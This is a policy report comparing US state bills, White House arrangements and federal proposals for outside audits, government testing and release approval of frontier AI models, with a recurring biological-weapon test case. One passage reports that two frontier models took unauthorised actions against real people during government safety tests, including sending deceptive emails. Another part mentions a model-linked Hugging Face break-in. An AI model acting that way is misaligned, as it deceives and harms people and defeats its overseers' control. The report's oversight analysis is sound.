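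The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with other large firms about the bill. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and promises outside review of them in some circumstances, so the bill would probably require fewer changes from it than from its rivals.

OpenAI has warned that the Massachusetts bill would cause confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The worry is reasonable, since a fourth state law would add another set of deadlines. But Illinois and New York have borrowed heavily from California, and one good evaluation could serve several states. The bill also lets a developer split the work among several evaluators, as long as together they cover everything.

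Another objection is that it's too early to require more than transparency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three enacted state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That argument is weaker against Section 164, which lets evaluators change their methods as models change.

### California's next bill would let the state choose

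On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. The bill would strengthen SB 53, according to her office's *ASSURE Act* (2026).

The new bill would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. SB 53 only requires large developers to summarise the assessments they carried out under their frameworks. The new bill would also define large developers by their spending on frontier AI research and development, with a threshold of $100 million a year. This would probably cover the well-funded startups that SB 53's revenue threshold leaves out.

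The bill would also require large developers to have "state-assigned embedded evaluators". *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes them as third-party auditors, so they would apparently come from outside government, although the state would assign them. Large developers could not opt out of this arrangement, whereas OpenAI can presumably end its voluntary one with METR and three other organisations.

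State assignment would remove one of the main weaknesses of the other measures. An evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. An embedded evaluator could also follow a model through training and see test results as they arrive, instead of receiving a selection shortly before release. Evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its outlook, so the state would need to rotate them or check their work.

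In September, California Governor Newsom signed laws on independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

The ASSURE Act would also let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders. Bauer-Kahan's office says these orders could be used to contain a critical safety incident or to make a developer disclose information about one. AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials could stop a model's training in an emergency.

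This would be a power to overrule a developer in an emergency, and SB 53 contains nothing like it. The bill would widen the definition of an incident to cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where a model has already done something alarming. But the evaluators' powers listed by Bauer-Kahan's office don't include blocking the release of a model because it is too capable.

AB 1 is at the start of the legislative process, and much of it may change. SB 53 lost its audit requirement and most of its maximum fine before it reached the governor. California senators introduced a separate package of bills on the same day as AB 1, which would temporarily ban self-improving AI and create safety standards, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

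### Whose standard does the outsider apply?

| | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: Safety Measures Act | Massachusetts: Section 164 | California: ASSURE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | Law, with audits from 1 January 2028 | In talks between the two chambers | Introduced on 7 December 2026 |
| Outsider's required task | None | Audit compliance every year | Audit compliance every year and assess risk at least every 120 days | Evaluate from inside the company |
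| Who chooses the outsider | No requirement | Developer | Developer | State |
| Standard | None for outsiders | The developer's framework and the Act's own duties | For the evaluation, the evaluator's own judgment of catastrophic risk | Still unsettled |
| Power to stop a release over a bad result | None | None | None | None described, apart from emergency orders |

The Illinois auditor mainly uses a standard the developer wrote. The Act adds some duties, but they concern publishing documents and telling the truth.

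The Massachusetts bill would let the evaluator judge risk without being bound by the developer's thresholds. If a developer reported that its model was below its threshold for biological weapons, the evaluator could still report that the risk was high. But the bill doesn't set a level of acceptable risk either. Two competent evaluators might reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer could reasonably object that neither had better grounds for its conclusion than the developer's own staff. Publishing the reasons for each conclusion at least lets other experts compare them.

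The ASSURE Act's name refers to standards, and Bauer-Kahan's office refers to "substantive requirements". The duty to assess a model is one of these, but it does not limit how much risk the model may pose. If the final bill has evaluators check the developer's assessment against the developer's own framework, it will resemble the Illinois audit with better access and a more independent auditor. The bill would leave less of the decision about acceptable risk to the developer if the state set the limit or told evaluators to form their own view.

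### The test case in the four states

In New York, as under SB 53, the developer could release the model despite the evaluator's finding about one step in making a biological weapon.

In Illinois, the auditor might arrive months after the release. It would check whether the developer had run the tests it promised and followed its own procedure for reviewing them. If the framework required a second trial whenever an outsider reported substantial help, and the developer skipped it, the auditor should report the departure and the Attorney General could sue. If the framework let the developer decide whether to run a second trial, the auditor might well find that the developer had complied by using its judgment.

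The developer could also argue that the model only repeated public information. The Illinois Act excludes such information from catastrophic risk if people can find it elsewhere in substantially similar form. The evaluator could reasonably reply that the novices who used ordinary search tools did worse.

Under the Massachusetts bill, an evaluator hired for the required evaluation would have to say publicly if it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. It could omit dangerous details, but would still have to disclose the disagreement. The developer could still sell the model and would not have to reply immediately. But its next risk report would need enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a conclusion similar to the developer's. That would be hard to provide without explaining why the evaluator's published finding is wrong.

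Under the ASSURE Act, a state-assigned evaluator might see the trial's results before the release and press the developer to repeat the trial or add safeguards. If the developer refused, the state would have a well-informed evaluator on site, but it probably couldn't issue an emergency order until an incident occurred. With a biological weapon, the first clear incident could be the attack itself.

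## Do the 2026 White House arrangements give auditors or the government a say over release?

Auditors get no say over a release. Under an accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026, each company hires an outside auditor, who checks the company's safety controls and reports to its board. The federal government has a say in practice, at least over models that are good at hacking. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models after the government imposed export controls on them, and OpenAI limited the release of another at the government's request. No statute requires developers to get approval before a release, and the administration denies that it approves releases.

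### The September accord

The accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", came out of a White House meeting on 29 September. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the signatories as Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump posted the document on Truth Social. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) says it has one page of text and one of signatures.

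Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four commitments at length. Each company promises to:

1. run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and make sure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
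2. give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator for "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended"
4. have an independent committee of its board receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and see that the company fixes what they find

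The auditor therefore assesses the company's controls, and "as intended" makes the company's own intentions the standard. A control can work as intended and still let a dangerous model through if the company set it too loosely. The auditor may still have to test the model, because the obvious way to check whether monitoring would catch a model breaking into another system is to have a model try. But the purpose would be to test the monitoring, and the commitment doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the model is safe to release.

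The reports go to the board committee, and the four commitments don't mention publishing them or sending them to a regulator. Reporting to directors could still be useful, since they can overrule managers who are in a hurry. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor might have reported those concerns to the board. At OpenAI, though, a board committee could already review release decisions. The Associated Press also noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's other steps or had promised to.

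The accord has no penalties. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". However, the Associated Press reports that the text suggests the four steps might one day become law.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published the deadlines that evening, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets them out.

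By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls

By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It is also to "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The arrangements set no deadline for auditors to finish, as Stan points out. A company could hire an auditor in December and still have no report when it releases its next two models. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the auditor must be hired a month before the standards for the controls it will check are due. That could work well if the auditor helps to improve the standards, though it would then partly be auditing its own advice.

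The companies also have a lot of freedom over what the controls cover. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats only as examples, and no deadline requires a company to cover a particular danger. Each company writes its own minimum standards, so the same weakness could fail an audit at one company and pass at another. Mascellino reports that the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might narrow these differences.

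### Can the companies police themselves?

Trump's main argument for the accord was that the companies have a lot to lose. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters, adding that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The first point has some merit. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, and a company whose models keep breaking into other companies' systems will lose customers. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than that to everyone else. The second point is weaker because the auditors' reports go to each company's own board, and rivals who don't see the reports can't do much to police each other.

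Trump also argued that outsiders find it "very hard" to get into the models because they are so complex. The models are complex, but the accord relies on outsiders to assess the controls, and government testers already examine the models directly.

A better defence of the accord is that it moves faster than the Illinois law, which won't require an outside auditor until 2028. If the companies keep to the deadlines, all six will have one by the end of 2026. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start", and Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate.

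Critics object that nobody can make a company keep the accord when doing so becomes expensive. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers would reduce the risks, since the public suffers the harm from unsafe decisions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents.

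The critics are right about the accord's text, although other laws could punish some kinds of cheating. A company that falsely claimed its auditor had found its controls sound might break SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business claims, might also investigate. But these laws deal with lying about an audit. A company that gets a bad audit, keeps quiet and releases the model anyway has probably broken only its promise to fix the problem.

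### Testing by the government

The government's own role before a release comes from separate arrangements, the oldest of which are CAISI's testing agreements. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. Microsoft did not sign the September accord.

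The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements provide for evaluation and research but not for government approval of releases. If CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer, who decides what to do.

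Trump set up a second arrangement on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in codes and electronic spying. Officials develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

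Developers can then voluntarily ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public release may be later still. A draft from May allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

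The NSA's threshold determines which models the government looks at, not how much risk is acceptable, and it concerns only cyberattacks. The law firm Ropes & Gray described the arrangement, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), as voluntary in form but with a government-managed review window before release.

### The releases the government changed

Although the order's design was voluntary, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within two weeks, citing national security. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

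The administration turned to OpenAI on 26 June, asking it to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. OpenAI agreed. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). By 1 July the White House had cleared both Anthropic models after a cybersecurity review and restored access, according to Ticong (2026), in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*.

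In mid-July, CNBC reported that the administration was now choosing which companies could use the latest frontier models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. In the same story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration provides approvals for private companies' releases.

That denial is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's announcement three weeks earlier that officials had approved a release. It might be narrowly true if the official meant that no company has to apply for formal permission. But from a developer's point of view, a model that it is allowed to sell only to customers on a government list has not really been released.

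Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The events of June and July support this claim, but they happened before the voluntary framework was finished. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't easily tell how often officials have changed a release since then.

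### A secret framework

The administration finished the framework in early August and showed it to a few large companies at the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gathered their accounts. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not publish) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that it does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Developers can give officials from several parts of the administration a nearly finished model to review for up to 30 days. Models with published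 weights appear to fall outside the framework, even though no one can recall them after release.

During the review, the model would reportedly be kept in a high-security environment, and "employees would be limited from accessing" it. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review would go further than most laws by also restricting internal use, which the EU Code and SB 53 barely address.

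The administration could publish which models it reviews, who decides and what happens after a bad result without revealing the test questions. Keeping those secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models for them. ARI, the advocacy group that had criticised SB 53 as too weak, complained that the rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, also objected, calling the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". By September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

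The arrangement may also be keeping other testers out. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Another possible explanation is that the developers might want to avoid a repeat of July, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the institute's tests, including sending deceptive emails. Either way, without the institute, fewer outsiders could check American officials' conclusions.

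### What legal authority does the government have?

The executive order doesn't give officials the power to block a release. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it doesn't affect any powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thought officials were running a licensing scheme anyway couldn't sue under section 3(c) alone.

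Export controls do bind companies. They generally let the government require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals in the United States. A company that can't reliably tell which users are foreign may have to switch a model off for everyone, which could explain why Anthropic did so.

Export controls are an awkward tool for judging whether a model is safe enough. They determine who may receive a technology, so a developer that could reliably exclude foreign users might be free to keep serving Americans. They also do little about a model that is dangerous inside the company's own computers.

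The restriction on GPT-5.6 was formally a request that OpenAI could have refused. But two weeks earlier, a government order had led OpenAI's closest rival to switch off its top models. After that, a developer would have good reason to treat a request as an instruction, even if the executive order describes the arrangements as voluntary.

This gives the government considerable power over releases, and it used that power faster than any regulator in the EU or the states. The power is also unpredictable, because developers have no published standard to meet. The public can't tell whether officials held a model back because of a test result, a general worry or a dispute with the company. Officials could also allow a dangerous model to be released without giving a reason.

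### The test case in Washington

In the test case, the developer disputes the evaluator's finding about a biological weapon. Suppose that developer has signed the accord and has an agreement with CAISI.

Biosecurity is one of the areas the accord names, so the auditor might look at how the developer handled the finding. If the developer's procedure was to consider outside evidence and then decide for itself, the auditor could conclude that the procedure had worked as intended. The disagreement might reach the board committee, and a conscientious director might ask for a second trial before the release. The public wouldn't learn about the disagreement, and the audit might not start until after the release.

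CAISI could repeat the trial on a version without safeguards if the developer provided one in time. The developer would find it harder to dismiss the same result from a government laboratory but could still release the model.

The NSA's classified tests measure skill at cyberattacks, so help with a biological weapon would not by itself make this a covered model. But a frontier model this good at biology is probably good at hacking too, and officials might already have been given access to it for up to 30 days. If the evaluator's contract allowed it to warn them, they could ask the developer to limit the release to approved customers, and could try export controls if the developer refused. Officials would then make the final decision, at least for a while. However, the executive order doesn't require them to read or answer the evaluator's report, and if they decided that biology was outside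 their review, the developer could release the model on schedule.

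## What would independent verification organizations decide?

Independent verification organizations, which are private bodies approved by a government, would judge whether a model or its developer meets a safety standard. The law determines whether a bad result stops a release, and neither California's SB 813 nor the federal FRONTIER Act would give a verifier the power to stop one. SB 813, a 2025 bill, offered a defence in court to developers that passed. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a verifier and respond to its findings, and would let the Secretary of Commerce block a model in an emergency.

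### What a verifier's finding can do

A government agency approves the verifiers, usually after reviewing how each one plans to test. A verifier then checks a model, or a developer's safety practices as a whole, against a standard. The finding has some legal effect, and proposals differ most over what it should be.

The mildest effect of a certificate is to give the developer a stronger defence in court if its model hurts someone. Developers can still release models without one.

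A finding can also count as proof of compliance. The regulator accepts that a certified developer has met its legal duties, while an uncertified one has to prove compliance another way. The EU's AI Act treats developers that follow a European harmonised standard similarly.

A certificate has the strongest effect when a model can't be released without one. Private bodies in the EU can already keep some products off the market by withholding a certificate, including certain boilers and medical devices.

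If a verifier sided with the evaluator in the test case, the consequences would depend on the law. The developer could lose a defence it might never need, have more to prove to a regulator, or be unable to launch.

### SB 813 offered a defence in court

State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 called the verifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". The Attorney General would have approved them after reviewing their plans for keeping risk acceptable. Certification would have been voluntary, and a certified developer would have gained a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage caused by its model.

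This might have worked quite well for ordinary harms, because companies fear being sued. It would have done less to prevent catastrophes too large for any company to pay for, because a legal defence adds little to a developer's existing reasons to avoid them. People harmed by a verifier's mistake would also have found it harder to win compensation.

A developer that failed verification could still have released its model without the defence, but a plaintiff could have used the verifier's refusal against it in court.

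SB 813 did not pass in 2025, but California returned to the idea in the legislation that Newsom signed in September 2026.

### Who sets the standard in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, including cosponsor Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines a frontier model by the same amount of computing power as SB 53.

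The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require two kinds of outside check. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would examine risks from the developer's internal use of its models as well as from their release.

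The verifier's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A developer's threshold, by contrast, usually concerns what the model can do. For example, a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million people would cause 100 expected deaths. If it would also speed up medical research enough to save thousands of lives, it could pass even if it were above the developer's threshold for biological weapons. A model below the threshold could fail if its benefits were small.

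Nobody can measure these quantities well, and developers will tend to be optimistic about the benefits. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count, or whether a company's profits do. Two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions.

Congress would write a very general standard and leave the details to others. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods in a plan. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifier only after finding that every part of the plan is adequate and that the verifier is independent of the AI industry. The developer would still write its own thresholds, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Those requirements could limit how high a threshold may be, though the bill doesn't require them to.

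So the Under Secretary would have a lot of influence. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, pointed out that the Commerce Secretary could appoint this official without any particular process, whereas the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. A Secretary who wanted lenient verifiers could choose an Under Secretary who would license them.

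### Who picks and pays the verifier

Under the July bill, the government decides which verifiers may compete for the work, and each developer hires its own. California's proposed ASSURE Act would instead assign verifiers to developers.

The bill bans developers from tying a compliance auditor's pay to the result of the audit, but it has no such ban for verifiers. The Under Secretary must write rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and sources of funding, and those rules would presumably include a ban. Putting the ban in the statute would be safer.

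Verifiers would get better access than the compliance auditors. A developer could stop an auditor from taking notes, but any security rules it imposed on a verifier would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect secrets. The verifier could ask for access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to report any serious limit on what it could see.

### After a negative finding

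The verifier must report at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks call for it. It sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften a bad report before officials see it. The July bill then sets a timetable, counted from the day the developer receives the report:

- Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended fixes.
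- Within a further seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
- By day 30, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the main findings together with the verifier's opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

The EU Code's drafters considered this kind of exchange and then dropped it. The developer has to respond to the verifier's report, and the verifier then gives a final opinion on the response. The public might not see that opinion, because the bill requires developers to publish the original report but not the opinion.

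The developer doesn't clearly have to fix anything, though. It can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond on time, but the list of violations doesn't include rejecting the verifier's advice. A developer could meet the deadline by responding that it intends to do nothing.

A clause requiring the Under Secretary to write rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license" might change this. But the clause is in the part of the bill about supervising verifiers, so a developer could argue that it concerns verifiers' failings. If Congress wants developers to carry out a verifier's recommendations, it should explicitly require that in the bill.

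The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a finding. This would be a sensible way to handle a dispute, particularly if a second verifier did the work. The bill doesn't require developers to delay a release until the result is in.

### When the Commerce Department can block a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk and inadequate safeguards would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral.

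A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger were too urgent. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

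Almost everything depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. This could cover any model that poses a serious risk now, even if an attack might be years away, or it could require signs that a disaster is close. The ordinary meaning of "imminent" favours the narrower reading, but the definition favours the broader one because it applies "present" to the risk, not the harm. A court would also have to keep some difference between an imminent catastrophic risk and an ordinary catastrophic risk, or the word "imminent" would have no effect.

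The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. Courts could review a final order, but they could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional one. The Secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for several weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

These orders would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to improvised interventions like the export controls of June 2026. Officials could avoid the limit by claiming to act on some other national security ground. Still, a developer could point to a published procedure and take its complaint to court.

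### What the revised bill changes

In early December 2026, Hashim and colleagues compared Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two other new proposals. The revised bill still relies on independent verification organizations and a regulator in the Commerce Department, and still lets the government block dangerous models. It was the least prescriptive of the three because it had no binding federal safety standards. (Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses verification organizations, but as part of a licensing system.)

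The power to block matters more in a bill like this than it would alongside binding standards. Without a federal limit on risk, a developer that gets a bad finding has not necessarily broken any rule, so the government has to justify each intervention.

The clearest change in the revised bill is that it leaves stronger state laws in place, so Illinois could keep its audits and California could still have the state assign evaluators. The July bill would have stopped states from setting their own transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting duties for developers. Its sponsors presented this as a way to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, according to the press release on Capitol Releases. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that the sponsors' summary listed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law among those the bill would override. ARI objected to this part of the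 July bill.

The change may have cost the bill some support. Obernolte, who led the July version, is not formally on the new one, although Trahan has said they are still talking. The July bill will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Trahan argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Transformer, 2026) that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the protections voters want. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but President Trump would still have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

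### The case for private verifiers

Supporters think that private verifiers could build expertise faster than a government agency. Capitol Releases quoted one endorser of the July bill who saw outside evaluation as a way to build capacity beyond "exec branch scrambles" and to learn what happens inside the companies. A private verifier can pay higher salaries than an agency and hire people without waiting for a budget. Under the July bill, it could also bring in specialists, such as a biology laboratory, while remaining responsible for their work.

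Private verifiers could also update their tests without waiting for Congress. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers and letting them improve their methods instead of writing one method into the statute. The July bill would require each verifier to explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology, and a verifier whose methods became obsolete would lose its licence.

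This is a good argument for letting verifiers choose the tests, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much danger the public should accept, since expertise in biology doesn't answer that question. The benefits test leaves much of this decision to the verifier anyway, because Congress hasn't said how to weigh a small chance of disaster against a large and likely gain.

The system would also take time to start, while the emergency power has no such delay. The July bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first available one was licensed. If the Under Secretary used all 180 days, the duty to hire a verifier would begin at least a year and a half after the bill became law.

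### Could a developer shop for a lenient verifier?

A drawback of competition between verifiers is that a developer can choose the one it expects to be most lenient. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

The July bill's main protection is that a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. A verifier with doubts about a model would therefore have a reason to report them, because losing its licence could put it out of business.

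That works only if somebody finds out that the verifier was wrong. Mortgage defaults are common enough to expose a bad rating eventually, but a model with a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe will probably never cause one, so a lenient verifier could go years without a known mistake. The Under Secretary's power to order a second assessment would help, because it could expose leniency before anyone got hurt. It would help more if the Under Secretary had to order some second assessments at random.

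Verifiers would also depend on fees from the AI companies they check. The verifier duty would apply only to a handful of companies, so losing one client could cost a verifier much of its income. The bill requires verifiers to disclose their funding and demonstrate their independence from the AI industry, even though the industry would be paying them. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers are independent, but the office could only recommend changes. Pooled funding, which Massachusetts is considering, would address this dependence more directly.

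Another objection is that a verifier might check the developer's safeguards only against the developer's own thresholds. The July bill addresses this better because it requires the verifier to judge whether the framework itself is adequate. The verifier could report that a threshold for biological weapons is too high, which the Illinois auditor would have little basis for doing, but it could only recommend a lower threshold, not require one.

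The bill does less to hold verifiers liable for their mistakes. SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in court, whereas the July FRONTIER Act protects the verifiers. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe unless the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Some protection is reasonable, as few organisations would take on this work if a single error could bankrupt them. But a careless verifier would have little to fear except losing its licence.

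Verifiers also depend on what a developer's staff tell them. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticised the July bill for omitting an earlier draft's whistleblower protections. Employees could report an incident to the government but would have no new protection if the company then fired them. An engineer might therefore hesitate to tell a verifier about a problem that isn't in the records.

Some in the industry thought the proposals already went too far. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft that preceded the July bill. Reporting every six months would be a burden, but not a heavy one for a company that has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years.

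### The test case under the revised FRONTIER Act

Suppose Congress passes the revised bill with the July version's procedures, and the developer is large enough to need a verifier. The verifier could be a different organization from the evaluator that ran the trial, and could still ask for the trial's full results even if the developer considered them unimportant.

The verifier agrees with the evaluator that the model gives novices substantial help with one step in making a biological weapon. It doesn't have to accept the developer's threshold, so it can still recommend changes even if the other steps remain difficult. The developer can argue that the model's benefits to medicine outweigh the risk. The verifier replies that blocking help with that one step would preserve nearly all of those benefits, and it recommends doing so.

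The developer has 14 days to respond, and writes that it disagrees and will release the model as planned. A week later, the verifier signs an opinion that this response is inadequate. The Commerce Department receives the opinion within 30 days of the original report. The developer may have released the model by then, because neither the report nor the opinion requires it to wait.

The release can be stopped in time only if the Secretary of Commerce considers the risk imminent. If the verifier considers it imminent, it must refer the case within 72 hours. It can argue that the danger will begin as soon as novices can use the model. The developer will answer that there is no sign of an attack and that the model helps with only one step of many. If the Secretary accepts the verifier's argument, a provisional order can delay the release while the developer adds the safeguard. If not, the developer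 can release the model even though the verifier has found its safeguards inadequate.

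## How would a release licence move the decision to government?

Under a release licence, a developer may not release a model until a government office approves it, so the office makes the final decision on every model. A blocking power leaves the developer more control, because it may release its model unless officials object. Of the proposals before Congress in December 2026, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licence. The House's SAFE AI Act and a draft by Senate negotiators would give the government a blocking power. Congress has passed none of them.

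### Two ways to stop a release

US law already uses both designs, one for new drugs and the other for most dietary supplements. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the company has to supply evidence that the drug is safe and works. Most dietary supplements need no approval, and if the FDA considers one dangerous, the government has to prove it.

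A licence and a blocking power differ most when officials do nothing. A developer that needs a licence cannot release its model until officials approve it, but under a blocking power it can release the model unless officials block it. A shortage of staff therefore makes a licence stricter and a blocking power weaker.

If a licence takes effect automatically when a deadline passes, the regulator has only the power to block a release. Between 1938 and 1962, a US drug application took effect after a fixed period unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market only by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress changed the law to require the FDA's explicit approval.

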